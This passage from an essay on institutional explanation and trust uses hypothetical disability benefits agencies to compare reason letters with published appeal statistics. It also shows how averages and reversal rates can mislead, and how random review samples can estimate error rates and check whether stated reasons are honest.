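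A good average can also hide a group that the institution serves badly. Suppose 4 per cent of claimants have a rare illness, and the agency decides only 40 per cent of their cases correctly. If it decides about 97 per cent of the other cases correctly, it is still right in 95 per cent of all cases. A claimant with the illness would be wrong to rely on that average, and without an explanation he might never learn that his illness was the problem. Vredenburgh could add that people need some way to find out that the agency decided their cases wrongly, however few of them there are.

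### Two agencies compared

Suppose two regions each run a disability benefits agency. The northern agency sends everyone it refuses two clear and sympathetic pages of reasons, but publishes nothing about appeals. The southern agency writes only "medical criteria not met", but publishes its appeal results. Last year it refused 10,000 people, 1,000 of them appealed, and an independent tribunal reversed 200 of the refusals.

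The northern letters are weak evidence that the agency is careful, because software can now write such letters for anyone. If 90 per cent of careful agencies and 75 per cent of careless ones send them, a letter raises the chance that the agency is careful from 50 to 55 per cent. The agency doesn't publish the results of appeals, even though the tribunal tells it every result. That may be stronger evidence that it is careless, as when a bank doesn't disclose its grade, though perhaps nobody at the agency has thought of publishing them.

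The southern figures are also hard to interpret. The tribunal reversed 20 per cent of the refusals it reviewed, but only 2 per cent of all refusals. About 2 per cent of the agency's refusals were wrong if everyone with a good case appealed, but 20 per cent were wrong if the refusals that nobody appealed were wrong as often as the others. The true figure could be even higher if the people with the best cases were too ill to appeal. And if the tribunal usually defers to the agency's doctors, a low reversal rate shows very little about whether the refusals were right.

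The agency could narrow this down by having independent reviewers examine a random sample of the refusals that nobody appealed. Suppose they look at 200 and find 12 wrong, or 6 per cent. That suggests about 540 mistakes among the 9,000, and 740 among all 10,000, or 7.4 per cent. Allowing for the small sample, the overall error rate is probably between 5 and 11 per cent.

Reversal rates can also mislead when people compare agencies. Suppose the northern agency makes the same decisions, but its letters persuade half of the people who would have appealed not to, whether or not they have a good case. The tribunal would then hear 500 appeals and reverse 100 refusals. That is still 20 per cent of appeals but only 1 per cent of refusals, so the northern agency would look twice as accurate by the second measure because its letters discouraged more people from appealing.

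A claimant has better grounds for trusting the southern agency's decisions, at least if the reviewers and the tribunal are independent. But a northern letter may be more useful to him if he wants to contest his own refusal. If he reads in it that the doctor recorded him walking 200 metres, and he can't walk 50, he knows what to appeal about, which he couldn't learn from "Medical criteria not met."

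The southern record also concerns whether the agency's decisions were right, not whether its reasons were true. The agency might correctly refuse a man because he has too much in savings, but tell him that he failed the medical criteria. While reviewing the files, the reviewers could also compare each stated reason with the notes staff made before deciding. If they matched in 190 of the 200 cases, a claimant who knew nothing unusual about his own case could be about 95 per cent confident in the reason he received, without seeing his file.
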